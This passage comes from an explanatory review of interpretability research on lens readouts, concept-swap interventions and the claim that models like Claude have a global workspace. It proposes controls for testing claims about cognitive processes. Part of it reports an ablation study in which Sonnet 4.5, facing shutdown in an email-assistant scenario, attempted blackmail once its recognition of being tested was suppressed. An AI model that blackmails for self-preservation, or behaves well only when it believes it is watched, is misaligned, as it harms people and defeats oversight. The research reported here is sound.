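| UCL sentences, gaze duration | 22.6 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 5.6 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 57.5 | 32.3 | 11.3 | 37.1 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.9 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 |

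The first two rows are the most persuasive, because people read the same stories in both tasks and the advantage reverses under both lenses. Differences between the texts can't explain the reversal. The pattern is less clear in the other rows. For the N400 on the UCL sentences, the shallowest layers fit better with the logit lens, but the deepest fit better with the tuned lens. For gaze durations on the filler sentences, the deepest layers fit better with either lens.

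Another explanation doesn't involve time. Earlier studies found that the final predictions of small models fit reading times better than those of large ones. Early layers of a large model may fit because, like small models, they predict the next word less well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing an early layer of a large model with the last layer of a small one that predicts equally well. If only prediction quality matters, the two should fit fast reading equally well.

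*Scaling and Context Steer LLMs Along the Same Computational Path* (Raugel et al., 2025) compared 17 language models with brain recordings and found that early layers best matched early brain responses and deeper layers best matched later ones. The match depended on a model's size and on how much context it received. Any two systems that build complicated features out of simple ones might show this order, so it is weak evidence about intuition and deliberation in particular.

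### Layer depth as effort

Some researchers treat depth as a measure of effort, not of time. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares the prediction at each layer with the final one and uses the term "deep-thinking tokens" for tokens whose predictions settle only in later layers. It reports that these tokens are associated with higher accuracy. In one answer by the open model GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after "+" and "=" settled late. Calculation may take more layers, but the difference could also arise because "and" is much easier to predict than "13". A useful control would be numbers that are just as hard to predict but need no calculation, such as the digits of an unfamiliar phone number.

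If models used more layers on difficult questions, they should commit later to answers they get wrong. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with the tuned lens on five models and a range of multiple-choice tests. The probability of the chosen answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Their table lists 85 correlations between being wrong and committing late. All but four are positive, but 58 are below 0.3, so in those cases errors account for less than 9 per cent of the variation in commitment depth. (The text gives somewhat different shares from the table.) A model can be confidently wrong, so using wrong answers as a sign of uncertainty may have weakened the correlations.

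In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether models use deeper layers for harder problems, without relying mainly on a lens. They skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and measured how much the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on later tokens, but it did affect the current prediction. They conclude that the second half mostly refines next-word probabilities. Harder mathematics problems didn't rely on deeper layers than easier ones, nor did questions with more steps. In arithmetic examples on a smaller Llama model, later steps of a calculation didn't use later layers than earlier steps did.

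If this is right, a correct answer that becomes the top-ranked answer in the second half of a network may come from refinement rather than a new stage of reasoning. But Csordás and colleagues averaged over many tokens, which could hide extra computation at the one token where the answer is determined.

Curth and colleagues limited each answer to a single token and made questions harder by lengthening the chain of family relations from two links to ten. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise a few layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. The smaller models mostly showed no such difference. They also copied vectors between versions of a story and found that models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain was longer. The evidence was clearer in models trained specifically on this task. So depth can depend on difficulty,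 at least in some models, but a model can need more layers for a longer chain without correcting an intuitive mistake.

### Curves that end in the opposite order

Later layers don't always move towards the more carefully reasoned answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, models had to count how often a letter occurs in a word. They did little better than guessing, yet probes could recover the correct count from earlier layers even when the final answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the last layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30 per cent. Treating the order of layers as the order of thoughts would imply that the model deliberated first and then fell back on a habit.

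The layer curves in that study are less conclusive than the probes because they cover only the items the model got wrong. On those items, the model's answer must end up more probable than the correct one, so some late movement away from the correct answer is likely whatever the cause.

A curve can also reverse when the model has no reasoning problem to solve. *Semantic Gravity Wells* found that when a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word, the probability of that word rose until about layer 25 of 28 and then fell, whereas it kept rising when the model disobeyed. If the late fall is an override, it overrides an ordinary continuation of a sentence rather than an intuitive solution to a problem.

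Even the format of the reply can cause a reversal. In the family stories with ten links, the logit lens gave the right relation for up to half of the items at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but for only 10 per cent at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model. If so, the last layers may have changed how the reply would begin without changing the answer.

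## What interventions add: multi-step reasoning and the global workspace claim

These layer curves don't show whether later layers use the answer that ranks highest in earlier ones, but an intervention can. In the sentence about the legs of the animal that spins webs, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the decoded word "spider" with "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5, and the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

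If no later layer had used "spider", the answer should have stayed at 8. Damage to the vectors might also have changed the answer, but it would seldom have changed it to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

### How the swap works

This is the same kind of swap as the one between "Spanish" and "French". At a given layer, let $v_s$ be the lens direction for "spider" and $v_t$ the one for "ant", and let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ be the matrix with these two columns. The first step is to find how much of each direction the vector $h$ contains:

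$$c = V^{\dagger} h$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the two amounts whose combination comes closest to $h$. The second step, written $\sigma$, exchanges the two amounts. The third adds the resulting difference to the vector:

$$h_{\mathrm{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.3, 0.4, 2)$. Then $c = (3, 0.5)$, so $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and half a unit of "ant". Exchanging these amounts gives $(2.3, 2.4, 2)$. The third coordinate, which neither direction uses, stays the same. The pseudoinverse is needed because the two directions overlap. A dot product with $h$ would give "ant" a score of 2.3, most of which comes from "spider".

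### Fifty two-hop questions

The spider sentence is a two-hop question, in which one fact leads to another. Gurnee and colleagues tried the swap on 50 such prompts, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. A swap succeeded only if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded on 54 per cent of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, 70 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 56 to 81 per cent. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

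A failed swap doesn't prove that the model didn't use the intermediate, because the lens's direction for it may be only approximate. Some concepts also have no single-token name. For one of these, Tchaikovsky as the composer of *Swan Lake*, the researchers built a direction from the model's average vector just before it would output his name. Replacing this with a direction for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked too.

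The successful swaps could also have another explanation. The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", so the swap would change the answer directly, without the model working out the number of legs from the animal. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer over different ranges of layers. If swapping the animal worked only because its direction contained a number, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent. This fits a two-step computation in which early layers identify the animal and later layers compute the number from it.

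### France, Paris and a replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler rival explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", "champagne" might activate a general direction for French things and "capital city" a direction for capitals, and the sum of the two might point to "Paris". The model would then never identify France as a first step. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer, though, because "France" and "Paris" would share the French direction.

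Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude because, if both words merely expressed Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, however, swapping the intermediate worked considerably better than swapping the answer.

But when Nanda and two junior researchers repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included pairs, like France and Paris, that do share a direction. Experiments on rhyme and arithmetic also failed to replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model. Experiments on multilingual prompts and misspelled words did replicate. Nanda accepts the main claim, that models store intermediate variables, but his data don't rule out a shared direction as the explanation for some facts in Qwen. To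 rule it out in another model, a researcher has to repeat the layer comparison there.

Another experiment on Claude could have the same explanation. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent, and the model answered with China's. They extended this to 192 swaps across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The new answer came first in 76 swaps, or 101 when they doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did.

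A shared direction is also most plausible for countries, since a general direction for Chinese things could point to Beijing, the Chinese language and Asia alike. The researchers give another reason for the difference: countries were strongly present along their lens directions before the swap, and numbers only weakly. Questions with arbitrary answers, such as whether the country's name comes before "Denmark" in the alphabet, would help to separate the two explanations. Swapping France for China should change the answer from "no" to "yes", and neither word is especially French or Chinese.

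Other groups have since reproduced parts of the work. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the Jacobian lens to a similar spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24. The article reproduces the readout but not the swap. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) altered concepts inside models that process both images and text, and could redirect the models' answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning. The effects generally grew when they used a set of related word directions for each concept instead of one. They found similar effects across several model families, although the models' internal organisation differed.

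### Rhymes, choices and sums

As in the Dutch example, a plan should affect the words that come before the planned one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the model had changed "coming" to "morning" before it reached the rhyme. This is much better evidence of planning than an early readout alone, but it is a single couplet, and the rhyme experiment was one of those that failed on Qwen.

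In another prompt, the model had to repeat or switch an earlier choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the readouts. Swapping the strategies reversed the model's choice in both cases. A simple echo of the prompt would not explain why only one strategy was strongly present, or why swapping it changed the choice.

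The researchers also asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The researchers suggest that the model "thinks in English" in some sense. But Nanda points out that an English word and its translation probably have similar directions, so swapping one would partly swap the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model uses the concept, but only weak evidence that it uses the English word.

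The lens can show whether the steps of a sum occur in the right order. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "49" to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49 all rose in the readouts from about a third of the way through the network. The value 21 ranked first around layer 71 (on a scale from 0 to 100), followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers then copied vectors between runs and found that each value affected the output at about the depth where the lens had shown it. Without that check, the order in the readouts would be open to the same doubts as any other layer curve.

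In a smaller Llama model, by contrast, later steps of a calculation did not use later layers, so whether layers follow the order of the steps may depend on the model.

### How much of the vector matters

All of these swaps use directions from the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each intermediate concept without it. For "China", they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average across all the intermediate concepts. They split each resulting vector into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, and used each part for swaps on 90 two-hop prompts.

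| What they swapped | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions | 60% |
| Only the part inside the lens directions | 61% |
| Only the part outside them | 28% |
| The part outside, with the inside held fixed | 6% |

The inside part typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the concept's variance but was about twice as effective as the rest. The researchers conclude from the last row that even the outside part works mainly by causing later layers to rebuild the concept along the lens directions.

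That may be right, but holding the inside part fixed also keeps the original concept at full strength, which by itself favours the original answer. A fairer test would set the inside part to a neutral value, such as its average over unrelated prompts. If the outside part still had almost no effect, it would have to depend on the inside part to influence the answer.

### Removing the active directions

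To see which tasks depend on these representations, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, across bands of layers of varying width. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

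The researchers included a control that removed random directions over the medium band. This control is fair only if it changes the vectors as much as the real ablation does. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions account for an average of 0.2 per cent of a vector's squared length, whereas the ten most active lens directions will usually account for far more. In a related experiment on how models describe their own experience, the researchers matched the size of the control changes to that of the ablation. The ablation made the descriptions much more mechanical, while the controls had little effect.

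Sonnet 4.5 was tested on 14 tasks. After the heaviest ablation, it could still judge sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, translating and answering trivia questions, scoring well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers describe the tasks it could still do as shallow, but those tasks also give the model a few options or a passage to copy from, while most of the others require it to produce its own answer. Trivia questions and multiple-choice exams can both test simple recall, yet only the trivia score collapsed.

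Mathematics problems provide a better comparison, because the model attempted the same problems both with written working and by answering immediately. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working. The form of the answer can't easily explain this difference. If the model keeps intermediate results along the lens directions, writing them down should make those directions less important.

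Interventions are harder to interpret when the model goes on to write a long text. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model wrote that this was a test in 71 per cent of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it wrote this in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail 13 times. They conclude that its recognition of the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda offers a "boring hypothesis" that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, and that the missing sentence then affected what it did next. He still expects some real effect. Keeping the written text the same in both conditions and measuring only the next decision would distinguish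 the two explanations.

### From use to a global workspace

The swaps support the claim that Claude uses certain concepts on the way to an answer. Calling the structure that holds them a global workspace is a stronger claim, about the kind of process involved. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons, in which the workspace has a small capacity and information enters it by "ignition", a sudden all-or-none jump in activity.

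Gurnee and colleagues tested several of these predictions. Besides multi-step reasoning, they looked for broadcast, meaning that many parts of the model can read the same content. In the middle layers, the components that process one position at a time amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A few attention heads specialised in copying lens directions between positions. When the researchers planted a concept in the model and asked what it detected, removing these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent. Removing randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

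The evidence on capacity is mixed. About 25 lens directions were active at once at a typical position, but several can express one idea. As the model read lists of unrelated words, the readouts contained only about six of those words at any time, and one or two at any single layer. For lists of animals, nearly all 80 words in the category appeared, including animals the model hadn't read yet. A limit at each position also matters less for a language model than for a person, because attention can retrieve information from any earlier position.

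To test for ignition, they blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's vector moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. The jump resembles ignition, but the part of the vector outside the lens directions also jumped, slightly less sharply. Training also contains only whole tokens, so a model might pull any unfamiliar blend towards the nearest familiar word even without a workspace.

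Other parts of the theory have no clear counterpart in language models. The researchers didn't find separate specialised processors. The brain's workspace also depends on loops that feed activity back to earlier regions, while information in a language model moves only forward through the layers until the model outputs a token, which then becomes part of its input.

### What the commentators concluded

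Anthropic published invited responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". For them, being conscious of something simply means that it has entered the workspace. They see clear signs that information in Claude is globally available, and preliminary signs that Claude monitors itself. They also note that Claude, unlike humans, lacks a body, lasting memories of its conversations, neurons dedicated to the workspace, and activity that continues without input.

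Dehaene and Naccache proposed further tests drawn from research on people. In one, the model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing another country's direction had a much smaller effect. They compare this to the way the prefrontal cortex suppresses a habitual response.

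Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, divide the global workspace claim into three, from weakest to strongest. The first is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. The second is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it is used. The third is that this stream is a workspace as global workspace theory describes it, linking specialised modules. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, they note that the experiments do not establish that such modules exist or that information is broadcast to all of them.

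They also identify a problem with the evidence on broadcast. The lens selects directions for their large effects on later output, so these directions should be unusually influential even if each one works by a different mechanism.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a broader version of this objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026). He argues that a workspace defined by what a model is disposed to say is little more than reportability, and that reasoning and flexible use naturally accompany it. On this view, ignition means only that the model commits to an interpretation, and broadcast means only that later layers tend to use reportable information. He adds that the researchers excluded the last few layers, where the readouts match the output, using a criterion they call "somewhat post-hoc".

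This is a serious objection to treating the results as a test of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues say the results are not such a test and take no position on subjective experience. The objection is less convincing against the evidence on reasoning. The lens selects the "spider" direction because, on average, it makes the word "spider" more likely. That definition does not guarantee that replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction will make the model answer 6.

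Hoel also questions whether the layer structure found in Sonnet 4.5 is general. The researchers found three sharply separated groups of layers in that model and treat the middle one as the workspace. An early analysis of open models, which Hoel cites with caution, found no sharp division. Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen, and the researchers mention more gradual transitions in some models. A model could use intermediate concepts without sharp boundaries between its layers, but if those boundaries are not general, the layer structure adds little support for a workspace in language models generally.

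### Reusable intermediate variables

A simpler account might explain most of these results. A model that solves problems in several steps has to store intermediate results somewhere, and it is efficient to store them in a common format that many later components can read. Nanda describes the finding roughly this way, as a "working memory", and declines to judge the comparison with a global workspace. *J-Space* likewise suggests that a shared format may be useful to any learning system that must keep results for later use.

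The table compares what the two accounts lead one to expect with what the experiments on Claude found.

| Possible result | Global workspace | Reusable variables | Found in Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping an intermediate changes the answer | Expected | Expected | Often |
| One swap works for several questions | Expected | Expected | Mainly for countries |
| Ablation harms multi-step reasoning most | Expected | Expected | Broadly |
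| Many components read the same directions | Expected | Expected | Yes |
| Ambiguous input jumps to one reading | Expected | Not required | Yes, inside and outside the lens directions |
| Unrelated concepts compete for space | Expected | Not required | In some tasks |

Both accounts predict the first four results, so these results barely help to distinguish between the accounts. The test with croissants and the Louvre doesn't help either. To avoid naming France, a model must first work out that the answer would be France and then use this in a further step, so both accounts predict errors when that intermediate answer is removed.

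Competition between concepts could be a better test of the global workspace claim. In a version of their copying experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on two things at once. Citrus fruits and farm animals appeared together about as often as expected if they were independent. But when either citrus fruits or the answer to a sum was present at a token, the other was also present only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a control. The answer to the sum also appeared in fewer trials, 72 per cent instead of 95. The results with the sum look like competition for a limited resource, but the result with farm animals does not, and any distraction might make a difficult sum harder to compute.

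More swaps like "spider" for "ant" would strengthen the evidence that models use intermediate concepts, but wouldn't show whether those concepts occupy a global workspace. A more informative experiment would add unrelated concepts one at a time while the model answers two-hop questions. If a limited workspace holds the intermediates, a new concept should eventually displace "spider" from the readouts, and accuracy should drop at the same point. There would be no reason to expect such a limit if the intermediates were only reusable variables, though too many added vectors could interfere with the computation in other ways. The experiment would therefore need a control that adds equally large vectors outside the lens directions.

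## Controls for a claim about a cognitive process

Controls like this one are most useful when researchers choose them before seeing the readouts. Once they have seen a suggestive word, they can easily think of a process that would explain it, but they find it harder to fairly consider others that would explain it equally well.

The table sets out a procedure for testing such a claim, using the example that a model writing a couplet chooses its rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it. Gurnee and colleagues found good evidence of this in one couplet, but the experiment failed on Qwen, so the idea needs a larger test.

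| Step | In a study of rhymes | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Define the process and its rivals without mentioning readouts | Planning means that the choice of rhyme affects earlier words. A rival is that the first line merely primes words that rhyme with it | Calling whatever the lens shows "planning" |
| Fix the words, layers, positions and metric in advance | Any of five listed rhymes in the top ten, at the line break, in the middle third of the layers | Chance hits from a wide search |
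| Match the prompts | Keep the first line but ask for an unrhymed second line | Words that come from the topic |
| Measure nulls | Shuffle the labels, try random directions, try untrained weights | Leaks in the analysis, and results that any direction or network would give |
| Compare lenses | Include a method that doesn't use the unembedding matrix | Patterns that the lens creates |
| Compare with a baseline that has only the text | Predict from the words alone which lines the model plans | Readouts that only repeat what the text reveals |
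| Intervene, with controls of equal size | Swap the rhyme and check the words before it | Content the model doesn't use, and damage that looks like an effect |
| Report both conditional rates, and the posterior for several priors | How often the rhymes appear with and without planning | A high hit rate that readers mistake for a high probability |

No single control is enough. For example, testing a probe on random networks can reveal that it would succeed on any network, but not whether a word in a trained model's readouts reflects planning or priming.

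### Matching prompts and interventions

Gurnee and colleagues came close to an ideal matched control in the experiment where "adjective" appeared in a passage's readouts only when the model had to name the part of speech. The question came before the passage, and the passage was identical in both conditions, so only the question could explain the difference.

However, the question may have primed "adjective" by mentioning parts of speech, before the model had worked anything out. If so, "noun" and "verb" should have appeared about as often as "adjective". A third question, such as how many parts of speech English has, could also test this, because it mentions parts of speech without asking the model to identify one.

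Interventions need controls that are matched just as closely. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it. For sports it answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the lens directions for soccer and rugby, it answered "Rugby". As in the two-hop experiments, they also built concept vectors separately and swapped either the parts inside the lens directions or the parts outside them, this time scaling all the changes to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers on 88 per cent of trials when they swapped the lens directions, 59 per cent when they swapped the inside parts and 5 per cent when they swapped the outside parts.

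Damage from a change of that size therefore can't explain the 88 per cent. But this is a weaker test of reasoning than the swap from "spider" to "ant", because here the swapped word is itself the answer.

A good test also includes cases where the intervention should have no effect. When the researchers added "lightning" to the model's vectors during the user's message, the word appeared when the model described what it had detected, but not earlier in its answer. In the rhyme study, the swap should change the words leading up to a rhyme but have little effect on the unrhymed lines.

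It is most useful to compare a lens with a method that has different weaknesses. Nanda was reassured that concept vectors built from average differences worked in the same bands of layers as the Jacobian lens, because those vectors don't depend on the lens.

Layer readouts can also be compared with descriptions from *natural language autoencoders*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its main findings with independent methods. Nanda expects these descriptions to correlate with Jacobian-lens readouts, because both rely on the structure of the model's word vectors, and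 thinks agreement between them corroborates each "somewhat".

### Readouts that seem to name an operation

Words in a readout usually correspond to topics, but Nanda and two junior researchers found a possible exception in Qwen 3.6 27B. On ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry that could be prose, the readouts contained Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". These tokens appeared much less often when the researchers added text that clarified the context.

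They then steered the model away from the tokens. Without steering, the model identified "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but with steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. Nanda's best guess is that the model had detected that a sentence was ambiguous and run a routine to interpret it, and that the lens had shown this process.

This would be an unusually direct readout of a process, but other explanations haven't been ruled out. The tokens might only indicate confusion or be a by-product of interpretation, and steering might have damaged the model's ability to interpret anything subtle. The researchers noticed the tokens first, then chose prompts where the tokens were prominent, and they used only two prompts for each kind of task. Deleting the tokens' directions, a gentler change than steering against them, had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary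 and mentions most of these doubts.

A stronger test would use new ambiguous sentences, some of which the model interprets correctly and some incorrectly. The tokens should be more common before correct interpretations if they reflect a routine that resolves ambiguity, but at least as common before incorrect ones if they reflect confusion. Applying equally strong steering to difficult but unambiguous sentences would help show whether the original steering disrupted one operation or many.

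### What the text alone reveals

A readout is useful only if it adds something to what a careful reader could learn from the text. The commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* who tested a lens on silent hint-following compared it with a word-count baseline. The lens scored higher on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.746 to 0.690, but by less than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

The comment doesn't name the metric, but the scores look like the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If so, guessing would give 0.5, and the lens's 0.591 on control questions without hints would be more than a third of the way from 0.5 to 0.746. Whatever the lens picked up on those questions could therefore explain a good part of its success.

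The interval around the control score extends about 0.06 in each direction. If the other scores are as uncertain, the lens's lead of 0.056 over the word counts could easily be due to chance. The commenter also reports that the test still found a signal without the model's written reasoning, but the score fell to 0.620, little better than on the control questions. This is a forum result about one model, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

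Singh and colleagues used a text-only baseline to re-examine a claim that models can monitor their own beliefs. Earlier researchers had measured how strongly a model's layers favoured a learned fact over a false one in the prompt, and sorted cases into three groups by this measure. They showed the model labelled examples and asked it to predict the group of a new case. For the baseline, Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them.

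On one set of labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time and the probe 57 per cent. Always choosing the most common group would have scored 42 per cent. The comparison between the model and the probe isn't entirely fair, because the probe learned from 450 examples and the model from 30. But it shows that the labels are partly predictable from the names, perhaps because some names are more familiar than others, so the model's modest success needn't involve any monitoring.

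No ordinary run can literally meet the condition that nobody could predict the signal from the input alone. A given model always computes the same vectors from the same text, so anyone who could run the model could predict the signal. The condition makes sense only for predictors with limited abilities, so the result depends on the predictor chosen. It is much easier to find a signal that a word count fails to predict than one that a strong language model fails to predict from the whole transcript.

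A readout that predicts worse than the text-only baseline can still add useful information. Researchers can test this by combining the two and checking whether the combination predicts new examples better than the baseline alone.

The usefulness of an internal measure also depends on the alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) detected harmful text with individual neurons selected partly by their Jacobian-lens readouts. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most attractive when there are no labelled examples, but their error rates are also hardest to measure then.

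### Knowing when the process is present

All of these comparisons depend on knowing which runs involve the process, and a prompt that calls for the process doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. For example, a model that has to rhyme could write most of the line without planning the rhyme, then choose a word that fits.

Suppose the listed rhymes appear in the readouts for 80 per cent of the prompts that ask for a rhyme and 40 per cent of those that don't. If the request itself causes rhyming words to appear in the readouts, they might appear 80 per cent of the time whether or not the model planned its rhyme. The readout would then be evidence that the prompt asked for a rhyme, but not that the model had planned one.

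One control is to test a readout method on a model built to run a known algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes several ways to build one. Tracr, a 2023 tool by Lindner and colleagues, translates a short program directly into transformer weights. If the program counts how often a word occurs and then checks whether the count exceeds a limit, a researcher knows that the model computes the count and where it does so. A method for finding intermediate steps should find that count.

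A compiled model can be a misleading test for a lens. Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates, and the model's last step normally uses only those of the answer. The logit lens applies that last step early, so it would completely miss an intermediate variable such as a count. Training can favor storing intermediate results in a format closer to a language model's output words, so this failure would be weak evidence about how the lens works on Claude.

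Small trained models are more natural, but researchers have to work out what they learned. One small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People might solve such problems by adding and carrying, but researchers later found that the model used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Anyone who had labelled its runs "carrying" because the task was addition would have measured error rates for a process the model did not use.

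InterpBench, released in 2024, is a set of ordinary transformers trained to follow chosen algorithms. The training procedure copies an internal vector from one run into another and adjusts the weights until the model's answer matches what the algorithm would give if the corresponding variable had been copied. The weights are more realistic than those of compiled models, and the intermediate steps are still known. But someone has to write the algorithm first, which is practical for counting or sorting and much harder for deliberation or deception.

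Researchers can train a larger model to have a known hidden behaviour, as Donnelly and colleagues did with their section sign. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoders on an intentionally misaligned model. They found that AI agents with access to the autoencoders investigated the model more successfully than agents with other tools.

Such training can make the behaviour too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal vectors before and after training on a narrow subject. The differences were clear enough for an AI agent to identify the purpose of the training. They seem to come from a concept that all the training examples share. Removing these differences made the models do worse on the training material and better on unrelated text. Nanda also suspects that such training can make a model always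 think about the training subject.

Suppose a model trained to give bad medical advice has medical words in its lens readouts whatever the prompt. Those words would distinguish it perfectly from the original model, but wouldn't show when it was about to give bad advice. The likelihood ratio therefore has to come from runs of the same model with and without the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests varying the training examples as a remedy, so that they don't all share one concept.

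A label for a behaviour doesn't identify the process that produced it. For example, two models might both follow a hint without mentioning it, one by weighing it against other evidence and the other by copying it.

Error rates from any of these models apply to an ordinary model only if the process leaves similar traces in both. Researchers can partly check this by measuring the rates on several kinds of model and on copies trained from different random starting points. If the likelihood ratio is 10 in one model and 1.5 in another, an average would hide the most important result, which is that the strength of the evidence depends on the model.

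### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that researchers have overcome this problem for rhymes, with a model that is known to plan on 90 prompts and known not to plan on 90 matched ones. All the numbers here are invented. One of the listed rhymes appears in the readouts for 72 of the first group and 36 of the second:

$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)} = \frac{72/90}{36/90} = \frac{0.8}{0.4} = 2$$

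With samples of this size, the 95 per cent interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.6. Suppose the prior probability of planning in a new case is 0.2. If a listed rhyme appears, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the probability to 0.33. If no listed rhyme appears, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the probability falls to 0.08.

The researchers then swap the rhyme inside the model. The earlier words change as predicted in 60 per cent of cases with planning and 10 per cent of cases without it, a ratio of 6. If this evidence is independent of the readout, multiplying this ratio by the readout's ratio of 2 gives 12. The odds of planning are then 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

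| Prior | After the readout | After the readout and an independent swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

A paper that reported only the 80 per cent hit rate would leave readers to guess which row applied to them.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two results are independent within each group. Among planned lines, the swap must work equally often whether or not the rhyme appeared in the readout, and the same must hold among unplanned lines. This could easily fail because some first lines strongly suggest a particular rhyme, which could put that word into the readout and also make the swap more effective, with or without a plan. The next table keeps the individual rates the same and changes only how often the two results occur together.

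| When the swap works | Both results, with planning | Both results, without planning | Combined ratio | Posterior from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the readout | 48% | 4% | 12 | 0.75 |
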